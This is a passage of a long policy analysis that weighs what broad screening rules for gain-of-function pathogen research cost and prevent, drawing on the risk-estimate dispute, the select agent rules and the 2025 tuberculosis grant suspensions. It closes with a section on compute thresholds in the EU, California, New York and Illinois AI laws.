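| Infections per laboratory-year in the records | 0.2% | below 0.014%, since none of the four infections involved a virus | about 14 |
| Better containment and training | no adjustment | assumed to make infection ten times less likely | 10 |
| Vaccination | no adjustment | prevents 65% of infections | about 3 |
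| Antiviral drugs after exposure | no adjustment | prevent 80% of the remainder | 5 |
| Infected workers shed less virus | no adjustment | assumed 100 times less | 100 |
| Quarantine | no adjustment | one contact or none, instead of about 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | no adjustment | spreads half as well | 2 |
| Result | one pandemic in 1,000 to 10,000 years | less than one escape in 33 billion years | about 40 million |

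The death toll accounts for little of the disagreement. Fouchier thinks a fatality rate of 60% is unrealistic because doctors never see the mild cases, but he doesn't estimate the true rate. Almost all of the gap comes from his lower estimates of the chance of infection (by a factor of about 2,000) and the chance of onward spread (by a factor of 20,000). Three round numbers (the 10 and the two 100s) together account for a factor of 100,000. Without them, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 400, which is still large but no longer absurd.

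### Infections that nobody notices

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby called both the factor of ten and the hundredfold reduction from quarantine arbitrary. They also thought Fouchier counted some precautions twice. Many of the workers in the historical records had already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% rate partly reflects those protections. They estimated from clinical studies that the reduction in virus shed by a vaccinated and treated worker was closer to five- to eightfold than a hundredfold.

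Fouchier's starting point is also weaker than it looks. With no observed viral infections, the true rate could statistically be anywhere from zero to three divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that upper limit is about 0.15%, barely below the rate Fouchier wanted to replace. High-containment laboratories in several other countries had also had accidental viral infections.

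Perhaps the most damaging objection is that two of the safeguards, quarantine and antiviral drugs, work only if somebody notices the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, the two together can't reduce the overall risk of spread by more than a factor of ten, however well they work in the other nine cases. Multiplying their effects as if they failed independently hides this limit. Unnoticed exposures also seem to be common. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a review in which investigators could find no direct cause for most laboratory infections. They also point to three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent material out of high containment to laboratories where no airtight cabinet protected the people inside, wrongly believing it was harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant.

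The historical record partly supports Fouchier, who points out that more than a century of influenza research had produced no recorded release. Some scientists suspect that the 1977 influenza epidemic began with a laboratory accident. Fouchier answers that nobody knows what happened and that containment was limited at the time anyway. He also argues that the next pandemic is far more likely to come from nature, which has produced one about every 30 years, than from a laboratory. That is probably true, but natural pandemics will come whether or not anyone screens research, so they don't affect how much risk an experiment adds.

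His claim that ferret-adapted viruses would spread less well in people is stronger, but if it is true, the research is less valuable as well as less risky. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a case in which only a quarter of the strains made in ferrets are dangerous to humans. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate, but health officials who used the results to decide which wild viruses to worry about would pick the wrong ones at least three times out of four.

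### Comparing modified viruses with natural ones

During the funding pause that began in 2014, the National Institutes of Health hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. The firm compared modified viruses with the natural strains that scientists already study. Casagrande (2016) presented the draft results in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. An influenza strain that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits in the study carried less total risk than the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic.

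The ranking depends on how much immunity people already have. A month later, Casagrande (2016) told the National Academies that exposure to the 2009 influenza now gave many people some protection against the 1918 strain, so the 1918 strain no longer served as the worst case. He also gave the example of a modified seasonal strain that is two to three times more likely to escape local control and might kill ten times as many people, which makes its risk 20 to 30 times greater. That is a good reason to take more precautions, but whether it is a reason to refuse funding depends on how low the risk was to begin with, and nobody had agreed on an acceptable level. He asked whether it made sense to suspend work on new strains while paying for work on more dangerous natural ones. A screening trigger based only on enhancement will likewise pass a project on an unmodified pathogen, however bad an accident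 with it would be.

Officials had also asked Gryphon for an absolute figure, and Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* why the firm could not supply one. Human error is the main source of accident risk, but they found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories, so they borrowed rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. In their model, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. The United States had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents or near misses, and apparently nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories were operating. The missing data affects both earlier estimates, but especially Fouchier's, which relies on people following elaborate procedures almost perfectly.

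Both estimates also leave out theft and sabotage. Casagrande calculated that if an insider secretly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would match that from accidents, because such an infection is much more likely to start an outbreak than one in a monitored laboratory worker. Based on how often broadly similar thefts had occurred, he thought security deserved as much attention as safety. If he is right, an estimate based on accidents alone may include only about half the risk.

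### Four reviews in seven years

The P3CO framework of 2017 screened this class of research narrowly. It applied only to work that scientists could reasonably expect would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. Epstein reports that the US health department reviewed four proposals in the seven years after the framework took effect. The department approved two in 2018 after changes that reduced the risks and increased the potential benefits. It funded only the less dangerous parts of a third, which arrived in 2019, and rejected the fourth in 2024.

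None of the four went ahead as proposed, so the trigger seems to have picked out projects that needed attention. The small number of reviews is harder to interpret, and Epstein writes that it surprised people who had helped to design the policy. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Some may have worked at the same institution, but their answers still suggest that several dozen institutions did such research, while the policy led to fewer than one review a year. Either the respondents thought the category was much broader than it is, or the policy was missing most of the research it was written for.

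Misunderstanding probably explains much of this. When the NSABB reviewed the policy in 2023, it warned that the term "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" was unclear. A reader could easily conclude that the rule applied only if the starting pathogen could already cause a pandemic, when any starting pathogen counted as long as the result was dangerous enough. The board also thought the trigger was too narrow. COVID-19 had devastated the world with only modest virulence, so the board recommended covering pathogens that were "moderately or highly" transmissible and virulent. It also wanted to end the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, on the grounds that an experiment's purpose doesn't make its product any safer.

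Some researchers objected to the phrase "reasonably anticipated" because nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent accidents has to rely on forecasts, since it makes no sense to finish an experiment to learn whether to start it. The policy that the White House issued in 2024 to replace P3CO defined the phrase to cover outcomes that relevant experts judge to have a "non-trivial likelihood", and excluded those that were possible but highly unlikely.

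That definition is hard to reconcile with the break-even formula. If M is $50 million and a flag costs $20,000, the cut-off is about 1 in 2,500. Most experts would probably describe a 1-in-1,000 chance of creating a pandemic pathogen as highly unlikely, so the project would pass under the policy even though the chance is 2.5 times the cut-off.

### The Wuhan grant and the origin of COVID-19

The best-known dispute over a possible miss concerns a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit, that funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Scientists there combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and tested whether the resulting viruses could infect mice engineered to carry a human receptor. The National Institutes of Health decided that the 2014 pause did not apply to the work and, when it renewed the grant, that the P3CO framework did not either. But it required EcoHealth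 to stop the work and notify the agency if any of the combined viruses grew in culture to more than ten times the concentration of the original.

At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the institute behind the grant, firmly denied it. Epstein thinks Paul was using the term for research that made a virus more harmful, which the experiments did, while Fauci was using it for research that required P3CO review, which his agency had decided they did not. In Epstein's view, the criteria left so much to judgment that the agency was entitled to make that decision, even if others would have decided differently.

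The condition shows that officials took the possibility of enhancement seriously enough to plan for it. But under it, they would learn of a more dangerous virus only after it existed, and only if the people who had made it reported it. A referral would have put the question to reviewers outside the funding agency beforehand.

The agency has said that the viruses in this project were too genetically different from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to have given rise to it. The dispute about the referral therefore doesn't depend on how the pandemic began, which remains unresolved. Many virologists conclude that the virus passed from bats to another animal and then to people at a live animal market in Wuhan. Animals were the source of almost every earlier pandemic of this kind whose origin is known. But the Wuhan institute had studied and engineered some of the closest known relatives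 of the virus. In 2020, Imperiale and Casadevall described the arguments for a laboratory origin as closer to a conspiracy theory than to credible science in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Five years later, Epstein found no definitive evidence either way.

The estimate of M depends on where the virus came from. If it came from a laboratory, the chance of such an accident must be far higher than Fouchier calculated, although the escaped virus might still have been a natural sample that no enhancement rule would have covered. The origin is unknown, so an estimate of M that assumes either one is overconfident.

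### A plausible size for M

The earlier example used a loss of $10 trillion and assumed that review removes half the risk. With those assumptions, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range puts M between $500 million and $5 billion for each year that a laboratory spends on the work. Fouchier's upper figure puts M at about $150, which is less than the cost of the time it takes to fill in the form.

The two sides are partly describing different laboratories. Fouchier supports the research only where conditions match those in his own facility, which somebody has to check. When a screen misses a project, nobody outside the laboratory may have checked, so his figure is closer to the risk that remains after a strict review than to the risk without one. If he were right about his safeguards and Lipsitch and Inglesby were right about ordinary laboratories, a review that enforced his conditions would remove nearly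 all of the risk.

For a rough middle estimate, suppose that better laboratories are ten times safer, as Fouchier assumes, and that only one strain in four is dangerous to people, as in Lipsitch and Inglesby's illustration. With the same 0.2% infection rate and 5% to 60% chance of spread, the chance of a pandemic is between 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 33,000 per laboratory-year, and M is roughly $12 million to $150 million. All of these inputs are uncertain, and M could easily be ten times larger or smaller. But the 1-in-100,000 chance in the earlier example falls within this range, so it is a reasonable guess for this kind of work.

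A high value of M would be a very bad guess for most research on pathogens. Lipsitch and Inglesby themselves say that scientists can do almost all work on highly dangerous organisms with little or no risk of an epidemic. Anthrax can kill a laboratory worker, but it doesn't pass readily from person to person, so an accident with it would be very unlikely to cause a pandemic. The high values apply to experiments that might produce a pathogen able to spread widely among people and cause serious disease, and to work with existing strains that already can. The first group is small. When the 2014 pause began, officials identified about 18 projects at the National Institutes of Health that might fall under it.

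Within that group, some experiments are much easier to give up than others. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argue in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that research that endangers human life is acceptable only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method could achieve them. When reviewers can suggest a safer method, they can remove most of the risk with little loss to science. Epstein is most worried about pathogens that would be very unlikely to cause an outbreak unless a laboratory made them. Studying one creates a danger and offers little protection against anything else. The P3CO guidance ruled out such work by requiring the pathogen to be a credible source of a future pandemic, but the 2024 policy dropped that requirement, which Epstein considers its most serious mistake.

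The conclusion from the earlier example holds for every value of M in the middle range. The wide screen is worth having at $20,000 a flag but not at $1 million.

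## How much harmless pathogen research is caught, and what is lost?

How much broad screening rules set back research depends on how many harmless projects they catch and what happens to those projects. The US government has greatly broadened its screening criteria since 2012, and since 2025 it has also imposed heavier consequences on projects that meet them.

### From fifteen agents to any agent

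*Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey et al., 2026) explains that all fifteen agents on the 2012 list for dual-use research were also select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US laboratories may hold only if they register. Scientists working with them were therefore used to assessing risks and dealing with regulators. A 2024 policy would have covered more than 100 agents, and nine research outcomes instead of seven. COGR, an association of research universities, warned that review committees could expect to evaluate substantially more projects. The size of the increase is unknown because the White House abandoned the policy before it was fully in force.

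Executive Order 14292, which the White House issued on 5 May 2025, has no list of agents. According to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), it applies to work on any infectious agent or toxin if the work seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, which are almost the same as those in the 2012 wording. They include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and changing which hosts it can infect. But the 2012 wording exempted work that interfered with immunity for a clinical or agricultural reason, and the order does not.

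On 20 July the United States Government (2026) made the order a permanent policy and again widened the range of research it covers. The policy also applies to research with a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes. It defines a biological agent as any microorganism or infectious material, or any component of one, that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment, which would include a mould that ruins stored grain.

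Because the definition is so broad, whether a project is caught depends almost entirely on the second condition, that the research could result in "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. These harms are serious but far smaller than a pandemic that kills millions. Some projects the policy catches will therefore be false positives in the sense used here, because they could not cause a catastrophe, though a sensible official might still want to look at them.

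The policy has two tiers. The government will not fund DGOF research, and no review can approve it. "Potential DGOF" research is work that could have one of the seven outcomes and such consequences. An agency may fund it only after an independent board has examined it, normally within 90 days, to make sure it is not DGOF research. The tiers differ in how likely the dangerous outcome is, not in how bad it would be. As in 2024, research counts as having the potential for an outcome only if experts think the outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood".

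For most scientists the first step takes little work. Everyone who applies for federal life-science funding must state in writing whether the project meets either definition. If it might, the scientist and an institutional committee write a first analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the work, a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk follow. The definition of that plan is puzzling because it excludes any plan for allowing DGOF or potential DGOF research, yet the policy allows potential DGOF research after review.

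Agencies could clear this up in their guidance to institutions, which is due by 17 November 2026. NIH does not appear to have published any by early October. (Its *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, concerns a separate draft biosafety policy.) According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), all the research that NIH identified in 2025 as potentially dangerous remains paused until NIH has its own requirements.

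### What counts as dangerous

The new review board has not yet reported how many proposals match these definitions. The closest substitute is a survey of published papers by Godbold and colleagues, who work for two research contractors and the RAND Corporation. They collected 20,099 papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. Nearly three quarters were about mutations in human genes, for example in cancer, and mentioned no microbe. They went through the rest by hand and found 145 that looked dangerous under the seven outcomes. Of these, 86 reported experiments and 59 were reviews or commentary.

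Of the 86 experiments, 47 were about drug resistance, mostly in fungi. The other 39 were about various aspects of how microbes cause disease, and 15 of those met the criteria, or about one in 1,340 of the initial papers. The resistance papers are hard to classify because drug resistance is itself one of the seven outcomes. In 42 of them, scientists studied microbes that were already resistant, but in the other five they produced the resistance in the laboratory, and a strict official might count those five too.

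The phrase also misses much of the research that does matter. Godbold and colleagues found 62 papers in which scientists moved a sequence linked to disease from one microbe into another, and only 12 used the phrase in the title or abstract. Not all 62 describe dangerous work, even in theory, because many of the sequences only help a microbe stick to cells, which doesn't by itself make a harmless microbe harmful. But an official who searched for the phrase would get thousands of cancer papers and miss most of the experiments the rules are meant to find.

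None of the viruses or bacteria in the fifteen papers is a select agent, so the 2012 list would not have covered them. They include HIV, hepatitis C and Japanese encephalitis. The list may have been right to leave them out, because an experiment can meet the government's criteria and still pose no catastrophic hazard. A hepatitis C virus that multiplies faster might well be worse for anyone who caught it, but hepatitis C spreads mainly through blood, so a laboratory accident with it would be very unlikely to start a pandemic.

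Experts also disagree about which experiments meet the criteria. In a study by Godbold and colleagues, three reviewers judged 22 papers on viruses. They agreed that nine were dangerous and six were not, and they split on the other seven. All three had more than 15 years of experience in biodefence, according to *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary by a longtime collaborator of several of the study's writers. Two of these reviewers picked at random would have disagreed about roughly one paper in five. Disagreement may be rarer among ordinary proposals, because Godbold and colleagues present the 22 papers to show how hard such decisions can be. But it may also be more common when funders decide, because they have only a plan to judge, while these reviewers could read the finished papers.

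Some of the disagreement is about what to compare the new microbe with. In one study, scientists added genes from a virulent cowpox virus to a mild ratpox virus to see if it became more harmful. Two reviewers thought this was not dangerous and one thought it was. One argument for clearing the study was that nobody could reasonably expect the modified virus to be worse than the virulent cowpox virus. That is true, but it might be considerably worse than the original ratpox virus. The 2026 policy does not specify which comparison to use.

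The choice of baseline affects some ordinary research. *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* (Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale, 2023) describes the most rigorous way to show that a gene helps a microbe cause disease. Scientists delete the gene, check that the microbe has become less harmful, then put the gene back and check that the harm returns. The last step makes the weakened microbe more dangerous, but only as dangerous as it was originally. This standard test therefore matches the first of the seven outcomes if officials compare the restored microbe with the weakened strain, but not if they compare it with the original.

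Several groups have put single genes from the tuberculosis bacterium into *Mycobacterium smegmatis*, a relative that rarely makes anyone ill, to see whether the gene helps it survive inside immune cells. Godbold and colleagues discuss this work as "dangerous" research (their quotation marks) done for rational reasons. The method lets scientists learn what a tuberculosis gene does without handling the tuberculosis bacterium. A broad trigger may therefore flag the safer version of an experiment, and if the flag is burdensome enough, scientists have less reason to choose that version.

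Godbold and colleagues think it likely that researchers are hesitating to propose important work on how pathogens spread and cause disease while the rules remain unclear. If so, any count of flagged projects will understate the loss, because it leaves out proposals that researchers never wrote.

### The pause of 2014

The first natural experiment is the 2014 funding pause. It covered only influenza, SARS and MERS, but it applied to work that might make these viruses more harmful, or more able to spread through the air, in any mammal. It could therefore include adapting a MERS virus to mice. Scientists need infected animals to test drugs and vaccines, and a virus adapted to mice is not necessarily more dangerous to people.

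Epstein explains that an agency head could let a project continue if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Necessary research that was not urgent had to wait for a new policy. The government released seven of the roughly 18 projects that officials had first identified, leaving about eleven.

The US health department adopted the P3CO framework in December 2017, more than three years after the pause began. Two of the paused projects then went to review and resumed with changes. It is unclear what happened to the other nine or so. Some may have changed direction, lost their staff or turned out not to need the paused experiments.

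The middle estimate for bird flu experiments put M at $12 million to $150 million for each year of laboratory work, which gives a rough way to judge whether the pause was worthwhile. Suppose that only one of the eleven projects was hazardous, and that the delay and the later review made a single year of its work safer. The pause then did more good than harm if each of the ten false positives lost less than $1.2 million to $15 million. A project halted for three years could easily lose $1 million in staff time, animals and results, but $15 million would be a lot. The pause looks defensible on these numbers, mainly because it stopped so few projects. If the hazardous project had resumed unchanged, though, the pause would only have postponed the risk.

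An earlier pause also lasted longer than planned. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both ferret studies, agreed to stop such work on H5N1 for 60 days, but they did not declare the moratorium over until a year later. Estimates of F based on the announced length of a suspension will probably be too low.

### Twenty years of select agent rules

The select agent rules grew out of a 1995 case in which a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by mail from an American culture collection. No law prohibited him from having them, and Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, Congress also required laboratories that held these agents to register, and their staff to pass security checks. Morse (2015) reports in *Pathogen Security* that more than 13,000 people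 had approval to work with the agents by the end of 2012.

The trigger in this case is the agent, whatever the experiment. This catches much work that could not cause a pandemic, including nearly everything scientists do with anthrax.

Morse reports that Dias and colleagues tried to measure the research lost to the rules by counting papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002 for anthrax, Ebola virus and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover. The costs per paper in the table are calculated from their figures.

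| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

The cost of a paper on the unregulated bacterium also rose by about 50%, so the rules can't be responsible for the whole increase. If anthrax research had followed the same trend, an anthrax paper after 2002 would have cost about $90,000. It actually cost $243,000 more than that, and the same calculation for Ebola gives an excess of $57,000. If the rules caused all of the excess, they added $1.2 million to the cost of an anthrax project that led to five papers, and $290,000 for a similar Ebola project. Both figures are above $220,000, the highest cost per flag at which the wide screen was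 still worthwhile in the worked example.

But the rules probably did not cause all of it. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not account for the kind of research scientists were doing, or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and of using them in high-containment experiments. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their salaries out of grants. The salary change should have affected all three fields, but the type of research and the cost of animal work may have affected anthrax and Ebola much more. After 2001 the government wanted vaccines and drugs against both, and the tests a drug regulator requires use a lot of money and animals and may lead to few papers. Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, confirm that such tests often compete with basic research for space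 in the highest-containment laboratories.

Morse worked for the agency that helps to run the programme and had co-chaired the committee that designed its first version, so he had some motive to doubt that it was expensive, but his objections are still good. The comparison also has only one control organism, which is weak evidence for a trend.

There is more direct evidence that the rules took time and money, though not of the total. Shurtleff and colleagues write that background investigations took between 3 and 24 months, and medical and behavioural screening another month or two, sometimes longer. The slowest investigations were for top secret clearances, and some institutions asked only for a simpler check. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on the required security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules were affecting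 their collaborations.

The number of papers a year on anthrax and Ebola still rose markedly after the rules took effect, because funding rose even faster than costs. New scientists entered the field, although many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In a later survey, 93.4% of responding investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated. The rules seem to have made research slower and more expensive, but large budgets made the loss hard to see. The same rules would have done far more harm in a field whose funding stayed flat.

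The benefits of the rules are even harder to measure. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported 88 losses and 639 releases of select agents but no thefts. The absence of reported thefts could mean either that the rules prevented theft or that few people attempted it.

### The tuberculosis suspensions

The 2025 executive order led to much more abrupt action. On 18 June NIH announced that it would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and in other countries without adequate oversight, and suspend that support everywhere else. It would not consider requests for exceptions. It gave everyone with NIH funding until 30 June, less than two weeks, to check their own projects for research that the agency had missed.

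By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, reviewed the list and found that at least 22 were for tuberculosis research. Citing the Washington Post, the group adds that Matthew Memoli, NIH's deputy director, put nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies on the list even though NIH reviewers had deemed them safe. Memoli had also sent the White House another 172 awards for possible suspension, according to a letter that Science obtained.

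NIH classed twelve of the tuberculosis awards under the outcome that covers resistance to drugs and other treatments. The Treatment Action Group says that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken it. The group is hardly neutral, and a few of the projects might still have produced more resistant strains. The concern was not new, since US officials had refused 60 proposals to put drug resistance into dangerous listed agents in the years before 2013. But tuberculosis is already widespread and spreads slowly, and resistant strains exist in nature. It is difficult to see how an accident in most of the 22 projects could have caused a catastrophe.

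If so, the reviewers had identified at least some of the false positives, and an official overruled them. Premise 2 requires that reviewers can clear harmless projects, but these reviewers had no power to do so, and the scientists could not ask for an exception.

The suspensions were supposed to last at least until the government had a new policy, which the Treatment Action Group expected later in 2025. The policy came in July 2026, and NIH then kept the research on hold until it could publish its own requirements. Its notice gives no figures, so it is unclear how many of the original awards are still suspended and whether any scientists have had their funding restored. Any awards still suspended have been delayed for more than a year.

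Any comparison between the harm from such a delay and the harm that screening prevents has to use invented numbers. Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year. Suppose the 22 projects together have a 1% chance of leading to something that reduces those deaths by 1%, and that the suspension delays it by a year. The delay then causes 130 expected deaths, or about six per project. In the worked example, reviewing a hazardous project reduces the chance of a pandemic by one in 200,000. If the pandemic would kill 17 million people, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the review prevents 85 expected deaths.

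M is then about 14 times F. That ratio justifies the narrow screen, which needs 7, but falls far short of the 225 that the wide screen needs. Replacing the year's suspension with a 90-day review would raise the ratio to about 58, which is still too low for the wide screen. At the high end of the range, with 1.6 billion deaths, the ratio is about 1,350 even with a year's suspension, which is enough to justify the wide screen. If everything the Treatment Action Group says about tuberculosis is true, wide screening could still be justified, but only if the pandemic is far worse than the one at the bottom of the range or the projects are less promising than these numbers assume.

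### Were the riskiest experiments useful?

Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale make the fullest case that society would lose a great deal without gain-of-function research. In 1928 Frederick Griffith mixed dead bacteria of a virulent strain with live harmless ones, injected them into a mouse and recovered live virulent bacteria. Oswald Avery and his colleagues later showed that the harmless bacteria had become virulent by taking up DNA from the dead ones, which helped to establish that genes are made of DNA. Scientists learned how certain genes cause cancer by moving them into healthy cells, and they make insulin by giving microbes the ability to produce it.

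Casadevall and colleagues also defend the H5N1 experiments. Nobody can reliably predict from a virus's genes whether it will spread between mammals, and H5N1 had no history of spreading among people for epidemiologists to study, so the only way to be certain that it had the potential was to experiment. The results made preparing for an H5N1 pandemic more urgent and identified some genetic changes that might warn of one. Casadevall and colleagues think some experiments are not worth doing, but they want scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of each one, and they object to blanket bans and moratoriums.

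In *Headwinds and harm*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson says he thinks this kind of argument confuses studying dangerous natural viruses with making viruses more dangerous than they are in nature. He accepts that scientists must study natural viruses. When the Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, scientists could reassure the public because they already knew that it did not spread easily between people. He objects to making viruses more dangerous, and he asks for one example in which such work helped to develop a diagnostic test, a drug or a vaccine.

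Most of Casadevall and colleagues' examples do not meet this challenge. Bacteria that make insulin are no threat to anyone, and Griffith's live bacteria became only as harmful as the dead ones had been when alive. Their closest example is rabies. Louis Pasteur and Émile Roux passed the virus from dog to dog until it caused disease more quickly, which suggests that it had become more virulent. They eventually developed a vaccine, but they made it by drying infected tissue, which weakened the virus. Rabies also does not spread from person to person as influenza does. For H5N1, Casadevall and colleagues claim that the research brought knowledge and urgency, but not that it led to any particular vaccine or drug.

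Wain-Hobson's test is too strict in one way, since early research often proves useful decades later and a warning can help without becoming a product. If the ferret experiments persuaded governments to buy vaccines or watch poultry farms more closely, that is a benefit, but it is hard to measure because health officials already feared that H5N1 might adapt to people. The size of the benefit depends on how much the results added to that fear, and whether a safer method could have added as much. Lipsitch and Galvani thought safer methods often could.

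Scientists had already divided along these lines in 2014. Epstein recounts that the Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both H5N1 teams, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely. It added that the risks and benefits are hard to assess accurately because results are often unexpected. That is a fair warning about any calculation of this kind, but it applies to the promised benefits as much as to the risks.

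This dispute matters less for the second premise than its prominence suggests. The H5N1 experiments are true positives on almost any definition, and if reviewers stop them, the lost knowledge reduces M, the net good that comes from catching a hazardous project. F depends instead on the harmless projects that the trigger also catches. Even if Wain-Hobson is right that the most dangerous experiments have produced nothing useful, suspending a study of how tuberculosis survives antibiotics would still be a significant loss.

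He insists that the controversy was always about dangerous research, not gain of function in general, and he calls the 2026 policy excellent. Whether the policy keeps to that distinction will depend largely on how agencies interpret "significant negative societal consequences" and whether they compare a modified microbe with its weakened parent or with the strains that already infect people.

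## What do compute thresholds for AI miss, and what could a miss cost?

Officials who screen pathogen research have to predict what an experiment might produce, and experts often disagree. Lawmakers who write rules for frontier AI have mostly avoided that judgement by using compute thresholds, which count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Two people with the same figures will usually agree on whether a model is above a threshold, but it is much less clear that the models below it are safe.

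### Why regulators count arithmetic

A developer trains a model by running data through a very large set of numbers and adjusting those numbers a little each time, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which does about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand chips would need about five weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations and about a year to reach 10²⁶. In practice they run below full speed, so it would take longer.

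A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips and budget for them. A firm that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to estimate compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. No single method is standard, but the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, so small differences between methods rarely matter for long.

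Compute is only loosely linked to danger. According to scaling laws, models trained with more compute consistently make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous if someone misuses them or they malfunction. Each of these links is imprecise, so Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter.

### Two thresholds, four laws

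The first US rule of this kind was Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required companies to notify the government of any planned or ongoing training above 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model do harm. The order may never have flagged a model before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 about 20 models appeared to have crossed 10²⁵ operations, but no known model had crossed 10²⁶.

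Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the European Union presumes that any general-purpose model above its lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The next article, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

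California set its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on specially chosen data), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) or other material modification. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, copy this definition almost word for word.

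| Law | Trigger | Main consequences of a flag | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A public report at release. Large developers also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | In force |
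| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, plus a disclosure statement that large developers file with the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI safety act on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the audits as the main difference from the other two states' laws.

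The state laws count a company as "large" if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. In California, a smaller company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must report incidents, but its report at release only has to cover details such as its website, the release date, the model's languages and its intended uses. If the model were hazardous, such a report would remove almost none of the risk, so M would be close to zero.

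### How a dangerous model can stay below the line

Better algorithms are the most predictable reason a compute threshold would miss a capable model. As researchers find more efficient training methods, the same capability takes less compute, so a model can fall below the threshold even if nobody is trying to avoid the law.

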